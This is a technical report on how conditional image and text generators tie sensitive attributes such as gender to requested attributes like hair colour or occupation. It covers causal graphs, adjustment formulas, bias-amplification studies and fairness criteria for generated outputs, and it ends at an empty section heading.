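# Removing the dependence of generated images and text on a sensitive attribute

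## Conditional generators, sensitive attributes and the causal terms needed

A face generator trained on celebrity photographs nearly always produces a woman when a user asks for a blond person, even though the user did not ask for a woman. Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention*. They trained BigGAN, an image generator, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled with 40 attributes, and users could specify only whether the person was blond. Men made up 3.97% of the blond faces it produced. According to *HSFM* (2026), CelebA's training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, so men are 5.7% of the blonds. The generator therefore made the existing imbalance somewhat worse.

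This report calls it leakage when a sensitive attribute of the outputs, such as gender, depends on the attribute that the user requested, because the two occurred together in the training data. Leakage also affects attributes other than hair colour, such as occupation. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, gave four versions of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion gender-neutral prompts for 20 occupations, and 76.4% of the 8,000 images showed men. Women are 48% of scientists in the US workforce figures they used, but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the images, depending on the version. Generated text has the same problem. Hu and Li (2022) point out in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation* that language models told to write a biography for a given gender tend to write about nurses and yoga teachers for women and architects and attorneys for men.

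### What a conditional generator does

A generator is a model that produces new examples resembling its training data. A conditional generator also takes a requested attribute y, and p(x|y) is the distribution of its outputs x given that request. For example, each face generated for the request "blond" is a draw from p(x|blond). These faces vary because the model draws new random noise z each time, so the generator is a function G that turns a pair (z, y) into an output x.

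Training examples labelled y have the distribution p_data(x|y), and the model's outputs for y have the distribution p_gen(x|y). Training pushes p_gen towards p_data. *Knowledge Diversion* (2026) divides requests into labels from a fixed list, sentences, and images such as depth maps or poses. How the request enters the model depends on the architecture.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns noise into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) made the design conditional by feeding both networks a condition y, such as a class label. The discriminator then scores image-condition pairs, so it should classify a convincing picture of a 3 with the label "7" as fake.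 This objective does not distinguish features that define a label from those that merely occur with it.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image x into a distribution over a short code z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from z. *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) also gives the decoder the label y, so that it represents p(x|y,z). The model's prior makes y and z independent. On handwritten digits, y determined which digit appeared and z captured the writing style, such as its slant. To generate an image, one picks y, draws z at random and decodes.

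Diffusion models, now the dominant image generators, learn to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise to real images and fits a network to predict that noise; generation starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The network also receives the request as an input at every step. If the request is a text prompt, an encoder first turns it into vectors. Stable Diffusion then uses cross-attention, which mixes the text vectors into the image features with weights that reflect how closely the two correlate (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). Many recent models instead process prompt and image together in one joint attention computation (*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, 2026). A setting called the guidance scale, w, usually controls how strongly the request affects the output; *Photorealistic Text-to-Image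 Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) gives the standard form.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a distribution that depends on all the text so far. Hu and Li describe two ways to give the model an attribute: as a number supplied as an additional input, or as a string of words, such as a tag for positive sentiment, placed at the start of the text as a prompt. A prompt becomes part of the text so far, so whatever tended to follow such text in the training data becomes more likely.

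All four designs fit p_data(x|y), including the features that accompany y in the data, so the direction of the leakage should depend on the data, not the architecture. A useful check is an experiment in *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) that removed every blond woman from CelebA, so all the remaining blonds were men. A standard diffusion model trained on this set still conflated blondness with gender.

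### Requested and sensitive attributes

A sensitive attribute, written a, is a property that should not follow from the request. Gender and race are the usual cases, but a nuisance feature such as the background behind a bird counts too. Nam and colleagues define it as a function of the output, a(x). The generator in their setting never receives a as an input; somebody looks at the finished image and reads it off. The share of each group for a given request is then

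p_gen(a|y) = ∫ 1[a(x) = a] p_gen(x|y) dx,

which is just the fraction of outputs for request y that show group a.

In practice, a second model, an attribute classifier, labels the images, and it makes mistakes. Nam and colleagues also ran theirs on the real blond portraits, where it classified 5.85% as men, compared with a true share of 5.72%. The drop to 3.97% is therefore probably not a classification error, provided the classifier does about as well on generated faces as on real ones. Gupta and Brown used an off-the-shelf classifier called DeepFace, and one of them checked 50 images by hand and agreed with it on 48. Such classifiers label gender presentation. A generated face isn't a real person's, so there is no self-identified gender to compare the label with.

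Whether an attribute is sensitive depends on its role in the request. If the user types "a blond woman", gender is part of the request, so it is fine for the images to show women. In *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations*, Dance, Orbanz and colleagues (2026) use the same CelebA portraits but swap the roles, making sex the request and hair colour the nuisance. Images of women in the dataset over-represent blond hair, and they want hair colour to keep its population distribution whichever sex the user picks. In the biographies that Hu and Li discuss, gender is also the request, and occupation is the attribute that varies with it unintentionally.

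### Causal graphs and confounders

In CelebA portraits, blond hair is associated with being a woman. Counting the portraits doesn't show why, and the remedy depends partly on the reason. A causal graph represents a possible explanation. Each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows returns to its starting point. The graph is based on a structural causal model, in which every variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal definition.

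A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither influences the other. For the portraits, an unobserved confounder u could be the occasion of the photograph. A fashion shoot is more likely than a football match to show a woman, and more likely to show bleached hair. Hu and Li use a graph of this type for restaurant reviews, where the restaurant's popularity and the customer's tastes influence both the sentiment and the rest of the text. Nobody can measure these directly, so their model infers u from proxies such as the type of food.

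Another graph seems just as plausible. Women may bleach their hair more often than men do, in which case gender influences both hair colour and the rest of the picture, and the sensitive attribute is the confounder. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, assume this structure, in which an auxiliary attribute affects the label and both affect the output. They also assume that no unobserved factor influences both the label and the output, which is a strong assumption for photographs.

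Neither graph has an arrow from hair colour to gender, because changing a person's hair colour does not change their gender. People who call the correlation spurious mean that this arrow is missing. Dance and colleagues concede that the causal relation between two such attributes may be unclear, but they think one can still want the nuisance attribute to stay at its population distribution, whatever produced the correlation. That seems right as a goal, though the resulting distribution may then not be the effect of any real intervention.

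### Association, intervention, counterfactual

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

Association describes what we observe and is written as an ordinary conditional probability, p(a|y). For example, 5.7% of the blond portraits in CelebA show men, a figure obtained by counting.

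Intervention is about what happens if one acts. Suppose a hairdresser had bleached everybody's hair before the photographs. What share of the blond portraits would show men? Bleach does not change gender, so the answer is the share of men in the whole collection, which is far higher than 5.7%. The notation is p(a|do(y)), where do(y) means that somebody sets y from outside. On the graph this deletes every arrow into y. The difference is easiest to see when the output distribution is split up by the confounder:

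p(x|y) = Σ_u p(x|y,u) p(u|y)

p(x|do(y)) = Σ_u p(x|y,u) p(u)

The two formulas differ only in the last factor, which weights the background conditions u by their proportions among blond portraits in p(x|y) and by their proportions in the whole population in the interventional distribution p(x|do(y)). The second formula holds only if u covers all the confounding. It also requires positivity, which means that every combination of y and u must have nonzero probability, because p(x|y,u) is otherwise undefined for the missing combinations.

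A counterfactual question is about a single case whose outcome is already known. For example, given a portrait of a dark-haired man, what would the same portrait look like if he had been blond?

Information from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one. In Pearl's example, a shop cannot predict from past sales figures what will happen if it doubles the price, because customers will react to the new price. Likewise, one cannot learn from a drug trial how a particular patient who took the drug would have fared without it. More data of the same kind does not help. A causal graph can help, because one can often use it to compute the answer from observations, as in the second formula above. But the graph is an assumption. Pearl notes that when one observed confounder affects both the cause and the outcome, and the cause affects the outcome, the graph has no testable implications,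 so the answer depends entirely on the assumptions.

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background of the case from what one observed. For the portrait, this means the pose, the lighting, the man's features and everything else that his hair colour did not determine.
2. Action: change the one variable, here by setting the hair to blond, and cut the arrows into it.
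3. Prediction: recompute the image from the changed variable and the background from the abduction step.

Kingma and colleagues did essentially this in 2014 without the causal vocabulary. They encoded a photograph of a house number to get z, then held z fixed and decoded it with different values of the digit label y. The resulting images showed different digits in the same style. In a diffusion model, abduction means running the denoising process in reverse, using the image and its actual attributes to recover the noise that would have produced it. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) describes the procedure. Hu and Li apply the three steps to text, rewriting an existing sentence with a new attribute while keeping the rest the same.

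If the generator produced the image, abduction is trivial because the noise z is on record. Keeping z and changing only y is a fixed-noise comparison, and it gives an exact counterfactual about the generator. For a photograph of a real person, the result is only a guess about the world. Dance and colleagues explicitly decline to claim counterfactuals for individual images, saying that these require untestable assumptions. They still call their target a "counterfactual distribution", although under the usual causal assumptions it is an interventional distribution in the terms above. This literature uses the terms loosely, so it is worth checking which level a given method actually works at.

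### Why leakage matters more in a generator than in a dataset

In CelebA, hair colour and gender are only correlated. In a conditional generator, the user sets the requested hair colour y, and no other variable within the generator affects it. Choosing y is therefore an intervention, and p_gen(x|y) equals p_gen(x|do(y)) within the generator. If men appear in 4% of the blond outputs and in a much larger share of the others, then switching the request to "blond" causes the share of men to fall, so the correlation in the photographs has become a causal effect in the generator. Because the noise has the same distribution under both requests, switching the request while holding the noise fixed must change the gender for at least as large a fraction of noise values as the gap between the two shares.

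Nam and colleagues call this "spurious causality", by analogy with the spurious correlations that mislead classifiers. They worry that a user who tries a few requests and sees the gender change with the hair colour will conclude that being blond makes a person female. Their experiments did not test this, since they measured images and not users' beliefs. The effect inside the generator exists whether or not users draw that conclusion. It can also affect other models, because developers use generated images as training data, and a classifier trained on them can pick up the same association.

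Matching the training data more closely does not remove the problem. Men appear in 5.7% of CelebA's blond portraits, and if a generator reproduced that share exactly, its user could still change the gender of the outputs by changing the hair colour. Nam and colleagues therefore treat matching the data and matching a chosen target distribution, such as equal shares of men and women, as separate aims. They also distinguish their problem from counterfactual fairness, which concerns whether changing the sensitive attribute changes an automated prediction. They ask instead whether changing the request changes the sensitive attribute, so methods for achieving one do not directly achieve the other.

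## Why observational training data ties the sensitive attribute to the request

A generator that fits its training data perfectly must leak if y and a are correlated in that data. A perfect fit means that p_gen(x|y) = p_data(x|y) for every request y. Splitting the right-hand side by the sensitive attribute gives

p_gen(x|y) = Σ_a p_data(x|y,a) p_data(a|y)

The model behaves as if it first sampled a gender from the blond training portraits and then generated a blond person of that gender. The share of men among its blond outputs is therefore p_data(man|blond), which differs from p_data(man|not blond) unless gender and hair colour are independent in the data.

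Now suppose somebody sets the hair colour from outside, and that gender is the only common cause of hair colour and the rest of the picture. The joint distribution follows the arrows of the graph: p(a,y,x) = p(a) p(y|a) p(x|y,a). Setting y deletes the arrow from a to y, and the factor p(y|a) goes with it. Summing what remains over a gives

p(x|do(y)) = Σ_a p(x|y,a) p(a)

This is the adjustment formula, with gender replacing the earlier confounder u. Again, the only difference is that conditioning weights by p(a|y) and intervention weights by p(a).

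### A worked example

Take 1,000 portraits in which half the women and a tenth of the men are blond.

| | Blond | Not blond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Men | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The fitted generator returns 50/300 = 16.7% men for "blond" and 450/700 = 64.3% men for "not blond". Under intervention, each gender is weighted by its share of the whole collection, 500/1,000, so both requests return 50% men.

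Reweighting the portraits gives the same result. We weight each portrait by p(a)/p(a|y), which is 3 for a blond man and 0.6 for a blond woman. The 50 blond men then have a total weight of 150, as do the 250 blond women. This weight is a density ratio, which measures how much more likely an example is under the distribution we want than under the one we have.

An audit that pools all requests can miss the problem. If 30% of users ask for blond people, as in the training data, the fitted generator returns 0.3 × 16.7% + 0.7 × 64.3% = 50% men overall.

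Intervention restores the shares of men and women in the training population, which may be unequal. Suppose the collection had 800 women and 200 men, and 50% of the women and 10% of the men were blond. The fitted generator would return 4.8% men for "blond" and 31.0% for "not blond", while intervention would give 20% for both. Gender would no longer depend on the request, but 80% of the people in the images would still be women. Generating equal shares would require a different target distribution.

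*CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017), an early causal image generator, trains one network to produce face labels that follow a causal graph and another to turn those labels into a portrait. Its graph for the CelebA photo dataset has an arrow from gender to mustache. Conditioning on a mustache produces only men, because almost everyone with a mustache in CelebA is a man. Intervening to set the mustache label instead leaves the share of men at the dataset's 42%, so the samples include women with mustaches.

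That result depends on the direction of the arrow, which the data could not determine. Kocaoglu and colleagues also fitted the labels with a fully connected version of their graph and with the same graph's arrows reversed, and both reproduced the label distribution almost exactly. In a graph with only two labels and an arrow from mustache to gender, setting the mustache label would produce only men, just as conditioning on it does.

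### Where the correlation comes from

Averaging over the sensitive attribute a with weights p(a) removes the leakage regardless of why a is correlated with the request, but the cause of the correlation determines whether the result is also the effect of an intervention. In *Let Samples Speak*, a paper on classifiers, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute spurious correlations to natural relationships and selection bias. For generators, captioning habits and unrecorded common causes also matter.

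Training data may tie gender to hair colour because the two are related in the population. If gender influences hair colour, the adjustment formula has a causal interpretation, provided that gender accounts for all the confounding and the portraits are representative of the population.

**Selection.** Suppose a town has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 300 of each are blond, so hair colour and gender are independent. A photo agency keeps portraits of 250 blond women, 250 other women, 50 blond men and 450 other men, perhaps because its clients like blond women. Its archive has the counts in the table above. Adjusting for gender still removes the leakage, but the agency's choices determined the gender shares and may also have determined what the blond men look like. For example, if the agency kept only blond men who surf, the generator will depict blond men as surfers.

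Adjusting for confounders does not always correct this selection bias. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives a graph in which any of three sets of variables removes the confounding, but only one also allows the effect to be recovered from selected data. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) describes combining adjustment with outside data on the full population. For portraits, a census could supply the gender shares but not the faces of the blond men whom the agency left out.

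In web data, selection is often hard to distinguish from other causes. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, 2025) labelled the perceived gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. In images whose captions contain crime-related words, the share of men was 57% above its usual level, and the share of people who look Middle Eastern was 206% above. Editors' choices of which stories to illustrate could explain much of this, but we can't tell how much from the counts alone.

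In a text-to-image model, y is the text that somebody wrote about a picture. The picture usually came first, so the causal arrow runs from image to caption, and changing the caption would not have changed the picture. The adjustment formula therefore doesn't describe a real causal effect here, although one can still use it to decouple gender from a word.

Caption writers tend to mention what they find unusual. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that captions include a gender word for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. If 20 out of 100 pictured mechanics were women, the captions without a gender word would cover about 6 women and 56 men. A model that learned "mechanic" from those captions would produce about 10% women, half their share in the pictures.

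**Unobserved common causes.** Suppose that the occasion of the photograph, u, affects hair colour, gender and clothing. Adjusting for gender alone gives

Σ_a p(x|y,a) p(a) = Σ_a Σ_u p(x|y,a,u) p(u|y,a) p(a)

The weight on u still depends on y, so the blond outputs would contain the right share of men, but too many people of both sexes would be dressed for a fashion shoot. The true interventional distribution uses p(u|a) instead of p(u|y,a), so we need to know u or at least have a good proxy for it.

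### Missing confounders and missing combinations

Usually nobody recorded u. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, recommends assuming that unmeasured common causes exist whenever nobody randomised the treatment, and then calculating how strong they would have to be to overturn a result. This clearly applies to web images and texts. Hu and Li consider labelling the confounders in a whole text corpus too expensive, and design their method for data in which only 1% to 5% of the examples have these labels.

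Positivity can fail even if the dataset records every confounder. If the 1,000 portraits included no blond men, p(x|blond, man) would be undefined, yet the adjustment formula would give it half the weight. Bulbulia distinguishes between combinations missing from the data by chance and combinations that cannot occur, such as a hysterectomy in a biological male. More data can fix the first problem. The causal question makes little sense for an impossible combination, although a user may still want a picture of it.

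Generators will produce images even for combinations of labels missing from their training data. CausalGAN's guarantee requires every combination of labels to have positive probability, but its training set had no women with mustaches. The network generated them by combining features it had learned separately, which is extrapolation that the theorem does not cover. Such extrapolation can fail. For example, a diffusion model trained on CelebA without blond women conflated blondness with gender.

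Rare combinations cause a milder version of the same problem. Men are 42% of CelebA's portraits but only 5.7% of the blond ones, so each blond man would have to count about seven times. The adjusted distribution is well defined, but the model learns about blond men only from these 1,387 portraits.

### Amplification beyond the training data

A generator that fit its training data perfectly would exactly reproduce the data's correlation between the sensitive attribute and the request. Many papers report that generators produce a stronger correlation than the data contains, an effect called bias amplification. These findings depend heavily on what the outputs are compared with.

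Studies often compare generated images with the real workforce. Gupta and Brown found one of their largest gaps for social workers, who are 82% female in US statistics but 22% female in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared 75 professions with labour data and found that image generators exaggerated the male majority in stereotypically male jobs but did not significantly exaggerate the female majority in stereotypically female ones. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that Flux models more often increased the share of women in female-majority occupations, whereas Stable Diffusion models more often reduced it.

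These studies measure the combined effect of the data and the model. They can't show whether the model added to the skew, because web images may already differ from the workforce in the same direction. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to an earlier audit of the same type. Curating the data makes more sense if the skew is already in the data than if the model added it.

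Seshadri and colleagues compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with the model's training data. For each of 62 occupations, they wrote four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [OCCUPATION]", and generated 500 images per prompt. As a baseline, they sampled 500 training images for each occupation from those with captions that mentioned it. An automatic classifier labelled gender in both sets, and they kept only images with a single face and a confident label.

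If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, their measure for an occupation is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. Average amplification looked large, at 12.57 points for version 1.4 of the model.

But on average, 59.5% of the captions stated a gender, while none of the prompts did. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions included a gender word and 10% of those whose captions didn't. The engineer prompt has no gender word either, and the model generated women for it at the same 10% rate. In the decomposition, "a caption that mentions an engineer" and "a photo of the face of an engineer" are different values of y, each with its own p(a|y).

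Seshadri and colleagues then made the two sets of text more alike, first by restricting the training captions and then by using the captions themselves as prompts:

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Without gender words | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| The 500 most similar to the prompt | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
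| Similar to the prompt, without gender words | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Any that mention the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the mismatch. The 0.68 figure somewhat understates amplification because many of those captions specify a gender, which the generated images matched 98.41% of the time, so 2.05 is a better measure. Some amplification remained after matching, mainly for particular prompts. It was 8.72 points for "a portrait photo" of someone in the occupation, compared with 1.11 for "a photo of the face". The measure excludes occupations that switch from a majority of one gender to a majority of the other, so it misses that kind of distortion.

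This doesn't make the outputs less skewed for users, who do type short prompts without gender words. It mostly changes the explanation for the skew, which is that the model has learned what an "engineer" looks like from captions that don't mention gender.

Later work supports a large role for the data but doesn't settle how much the models add. Girrbach and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 3,710 social categories with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. For each category, they compared the share of women in these images with the share in LAION-400M images whose captions contain the same word. A linear fit to the data shares explained 63% to 64% of the variance in the models' shares. Categories with more women in the data also tended to have more women in the outputs. The models could still be amplifying the differences between categories, because a line steeper than one-to-one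 can fit just as well. Girrbach and colleagues also counted images whose captions contain gender words, so the caption mismatch may account for some of the unexplained variance.

In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) call the earlier evidence inconclusive. They contrast the caption result with a study by Friedrich and colleagues, who selected training images by their similarity to the prompt and found amplification. To avoid having to match training images to prompts, Zhang and Lin's group trained generators that take no prompt, on CelebA and on a set of fashion photographs, and applied the same classifier to real and generated images. For clear-cut attributes, including gender and blond hair, a large diffusion model's frequencies differed from the data by an average of 0.71 points on CelebA and 0.98 on the fashion set. For graded attributes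 such as smiling, the smallest average differences were 3.25 and 4.73 points. Many images lie near the classifier's threshold for these attributes, so a slight change in the images flips many labels. BigGAN had larger shifts than the large diffusion model, which is consistent with BigGAN's underproduction of blond men.

These small numbers are reassuring about single attributes but provide little evidence about leakage. A generator trained on the 1,000 portraits could return 300 blond women, 200 non-blond women, 500 dark-haired men and no blond men. Its output would match the data's shares of men and blonds exactly, but the association between gender and hair color would be much stronger than in the data.

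Amplification also depends on the settings used to sample images from a trained model. Roos and colleagues varied these settings while keeping the models fixed. One model had learned handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where 90% of the training images had the colour assigned to their digit. The share of generated images with the assigned colour was below 90% with few denoising steps and above 90% with many. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", between 94.9% and 98.7% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed men, depending on the number of steps. Stronger guidance also increased the bias in their experiments. They suspect that numerical errors from taking few steps push samples away from the most typical images, and suggest that the distribution a model has learned is the one it approaches with very many steps. If so, some of the reduction in bias at low step counts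 comes from approximation error.

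## What counterfactual fairness and related criteria ask of a generator

Formal definitions of fairness mostly concern decisions, such as whom a college admits. A generator doesn't make decisions about people, so these definitions must be adapted before they apply to it. Counterfactual fairness looks closest to leakage because both concern what happens when somebody sets an attribute from outside, although the attribute being set is different.

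### Counterfactual fairness for predictors

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced the criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A program's prediction about a person, such as their first-year grades at law school, is fair to that person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group.

To state this exactly, let a be the person's sensitive attribute and v the other recorded features, such as test scores. Let b be the background, meaning factors that none of the recorded variables cause. D(a,b) is the decision for a person with attribute a and background b. (Kusner and colleagues write A, X, U and Ŷ for a, v, b and D.) The decision is counterfactually fair if

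P(D(a,b) = d | v, a) = P(D(a′,b) = d | v, a)

for every record (v, a), every possible decision d and every other group a′.

Both sides condition on the same v and a, so they describe the same actual person. Because b is not observed, the abduction step infers a probability distribution for it from the record. The right-hand side then sets the sensitive attribute to a′ and recomputes everything that depends on it, including features. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) warns that changing the group label alone does not produce a counterfactual.

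Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) work through the law school case in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the entrance score is 150 + 5a + b, where a is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the other. A student with a = 0 who scored 157 has b = 7 and would have scored 162 in the other group. A predictor that uses only the score treats these two versions of the student differently, while one that uses only b treats them the same. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that a does not influence. Zuo and colleagues show that a predictor can also use features that a influences and still be fair, for example by averaging the student's actual and counterfactual scores. The average is 159.5 whichever group the student belongs to.

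A model can be unfair even if it leaves out the sensitive attribute. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. If the insurer uses both race and car colour in a linear model, it can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race.

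Whether a generator counts as counterfactually fair depends on the causal model. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) defines counterfactual fairness relative to the true causal model of the world, which practitioners can only try to approximate. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), someone must also choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. For race, this means deciding how much of a person's life would have been different if they had been of another race.

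### The reversal in conditional generation

Conditional generation reverses these roles, as Nam and colleagues point out.

| | Counterfactual fairness | Conditional generation |
|---|---|---|
| Set from outside | The person's sensitive attribute a | The requested attribute y |
| Should not change | The decision D | The sensitive attribute a(x) of the output |
| Held fixed | The person's background b | The noise z |
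| Source of the counterfactual | An assumed causal model | A second run of the generator |

Withholding the variables that the sensitive attribute *a* influences can make a predictor counterfactually fair. This doesn't work for a generator that receives only the word "blond" and some noise, because gender first appears in the output. But we can compare a generator's outputs exactly while holding the noise fixed, whereas we can't observe how a student's life would have gone with a different value of *a*.

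### Four criteria for generated outputs

The independence criterion requires the share of each sensitive group to be the same for every request:

p_gen(a|y) = p_gen(a|y′) for all a, y and y′.

The independence criterion is the counterpart of demographic parity, which requires a decision to be equally common in every group, P(D|a) = P(D|a′). The generator fitted to the 1,000 portraits fails it.

A generator that draws only women satisfies the independence criterion. The criterion also doesn't constrain how the members of each group look. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of demographic parity in admissions, where a university could meet its quota of women by admitting only those who had faced few barriers. Likewise, a generator could produce the right share of blond men but depict them all as surfers.

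A generator matches a target distribution when p_gen(a|y) = q(a|y), for shares q chosen in advance. If q is the same for every request, as with equal shares, a generator that matches it also satisfies independence. If q varies with the request, the two criteria conflict. For example, a generator that matches US workforce figures has to show a larger share of women for "social worker" than for "scientist".

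Fixed-noise invariance is about individual samples. It requires

a(G(z,y)) = a(G(z,y′))

for almost every noise value z and all requests y and y′. The hair should change with the request, but the gender should not. This implies independence, because z has the same distribution under every request.

The converse is false. Suppose z is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a = 1 means the output shows a man. For "blond", the generator produces a man when z is above 0.5. For "not blond", it produces a man when z is below 0.5. Both requests return 50% men, so the generator satisfies both independence and an equal-shares target. But every sample changes gender when the hair colour changes. For example, z = 0.8 gives a blond man and a dark-haired woman.

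More generally, let p and p′ be the shares of men for two requests. The fraction of noise values at which the gender flips can range from |p − p′| to the smaller of p + p′ and 2 − p − p′. This range is 0% to 100% if both shares are 50%, and 0% to 40% if both are 20%. Counting men and women in separately drawn batches can't narrow it further.

Whether the flips matter depends on how people use the generator. Someone who needs 20 portraits for a brochure would never notice them, but someone who likes one portrait and reruns the generator with the same noise to change the hair would get a different person.

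The fourth criterion applies when the prompt itself mentions a sensitive attribute, as in "My daughter is good at maths. What should she study?" Let r be the response and c the rest of the prompt. Invariance to the demographic detail means that

p(r|c,a) = p(r|c,a′).

As in counterfactual fairness, the sensitive attribute is part of the input, but the output is a response instead of a decision. A response about a son will use different pronouns from one about a daughter, so it makes more sense to compare a property of the responses, such as which subjects they recommend, than their exact wording.

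Replacing the word that states an applicant's sex doesn't produce the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues define. Suppose the prompt contains a CV that mentions a women's rugby team. If the applicant had been a man, that line would have been different too. A word swap leaves it in place and measures only the effect of stating the applicant's sex. This is closer to path-dependent counterfactual fairness, a variant that Zuo and colleagues describe, in which somebody lists the causal paths from the sensitive attribute to the decision that count as unfair. Features that lie on none of these paths keep their actual values. If stating the applicant's sex is the only unfair path, everything else in the prompt stays the same.

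### When there is a true source image

Some conditional generators try to restore damaged pictures. When the picture is of a real person, a natural requirement is that the output should show someone from the same group as that person. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) developed criteria for this case in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, after a program called PULSE turned a low-resolution photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man.

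Let x* be the true image, y its blurry version and x the reconstruction. Jalal and colleagues define three criteria:

- Representation demographic parity: P(a(x) = i | a(x*) = i) is the same for every group i, so each group has the same chance of a reconstruction in the right group.
- Proportional representation: P(a(x) = i) = P(a(x*) = i) for every i, so the outputs have the same overall group shares as the true images.
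- Conditional proportional representation: P(a(x) = i | y) = P(a(x*) = i | y) for every i and almost every y, so the shares also match among all the images that could have produced a given blurry picture.

The third criterion implies the second, as averaging over y shows. The third criterion also requires randomness. Suppose 80% of the animals in a collection are dogs, and a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce any given blur. The probability of a dog is then at least 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds, for every blur, so a program that always makes the most probable guess will never draw a cat.

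Jalal and colleagues tested this with a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats, using 500 pictures of dogs and 125 of cats reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. PULSE turned 101 cats into dogs and only 10 dogs into cats. Their own method, posterior sampling, draws a random image from the distribution of images that fit the reduced picture. It turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats, which left the overall share of cats at 18%, close to the true 20%. The error rates were still unequal, since 56% of the cats came out as dogs but only 12% of the dogs came out as cats.

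This gap is unavoidable. Suppose every animal has the same probability α of being reconstructed as the right species. Dogs then make up 0.8α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.2 + 0.6α of the output, which equals 0.8 only if α = 1. Representation demographic parity and proportional representation are therefore compatible only if the reconstructions never confuse the species. Jalal and colleagues prove the same result for any number of groups, if one group makes up more than half of the population and the blurry images don't fully distinguish it from the rest.

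They also show that representation demographic parity depends on how one draws the groups. When a program reconstructs a South Asian face as East Asian, that is an error if the two are separate groups but not if both count as Asian. The program therefore can't have equal success rates under both groupings. Posterior sampling is the only method that satisfies conditional proportional representation for every grouping.

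A request such as "a blond person" has no true image x*, so representation demographic parity has no meaning and the incompatibility result doesn't apply. The result becomes relevant if the user uploads a photograph for the generator to restore.

Conditional proportional representation does carry over to generators. If we treat each training image as x* and its label as y, the criterion becomes p_gen(a|y) = p_data(a|y). Unfortunately, a generator that perfectly fits its training data satisfies this even though it reproduces the leakage in that data. The criterion makes sense for restoration because a blurry photograph, unlike the word "blond", is evidence about a particular person.

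In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) add a criterion between these two cases. If the request contains no information about race, the outputs should show every race equally often. They averaged many faces, reduced the averages to 4 × 4 pixels and had three methods reconstruct each one 100 times. When they trained one of the methods, a diffusion model called DDRM, on a set of faces that was more than 80% white, the share of one race differed from the equal share of one seventh by 80 percentage points. Training on a balanced set reduced the largest deviation to 9 points.

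None of the three methods passed a statistical test for equal shares, even with balanced training data. The test is demanding, and the classifier that labelled race was only about 71% accurate on the original dataset. Classification errors could therefore explain part of a modest deviation, but they could not explain one of 80 points.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues also show why equal success rates are not enough. Suppose there are four groups of equal size, and half of each group's reconstructions are correct. If all the incorrect reconstructions from groups 2, 3 and 4 end up in group 1, then group 1 makes up half of the output instead of a quarter.

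### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

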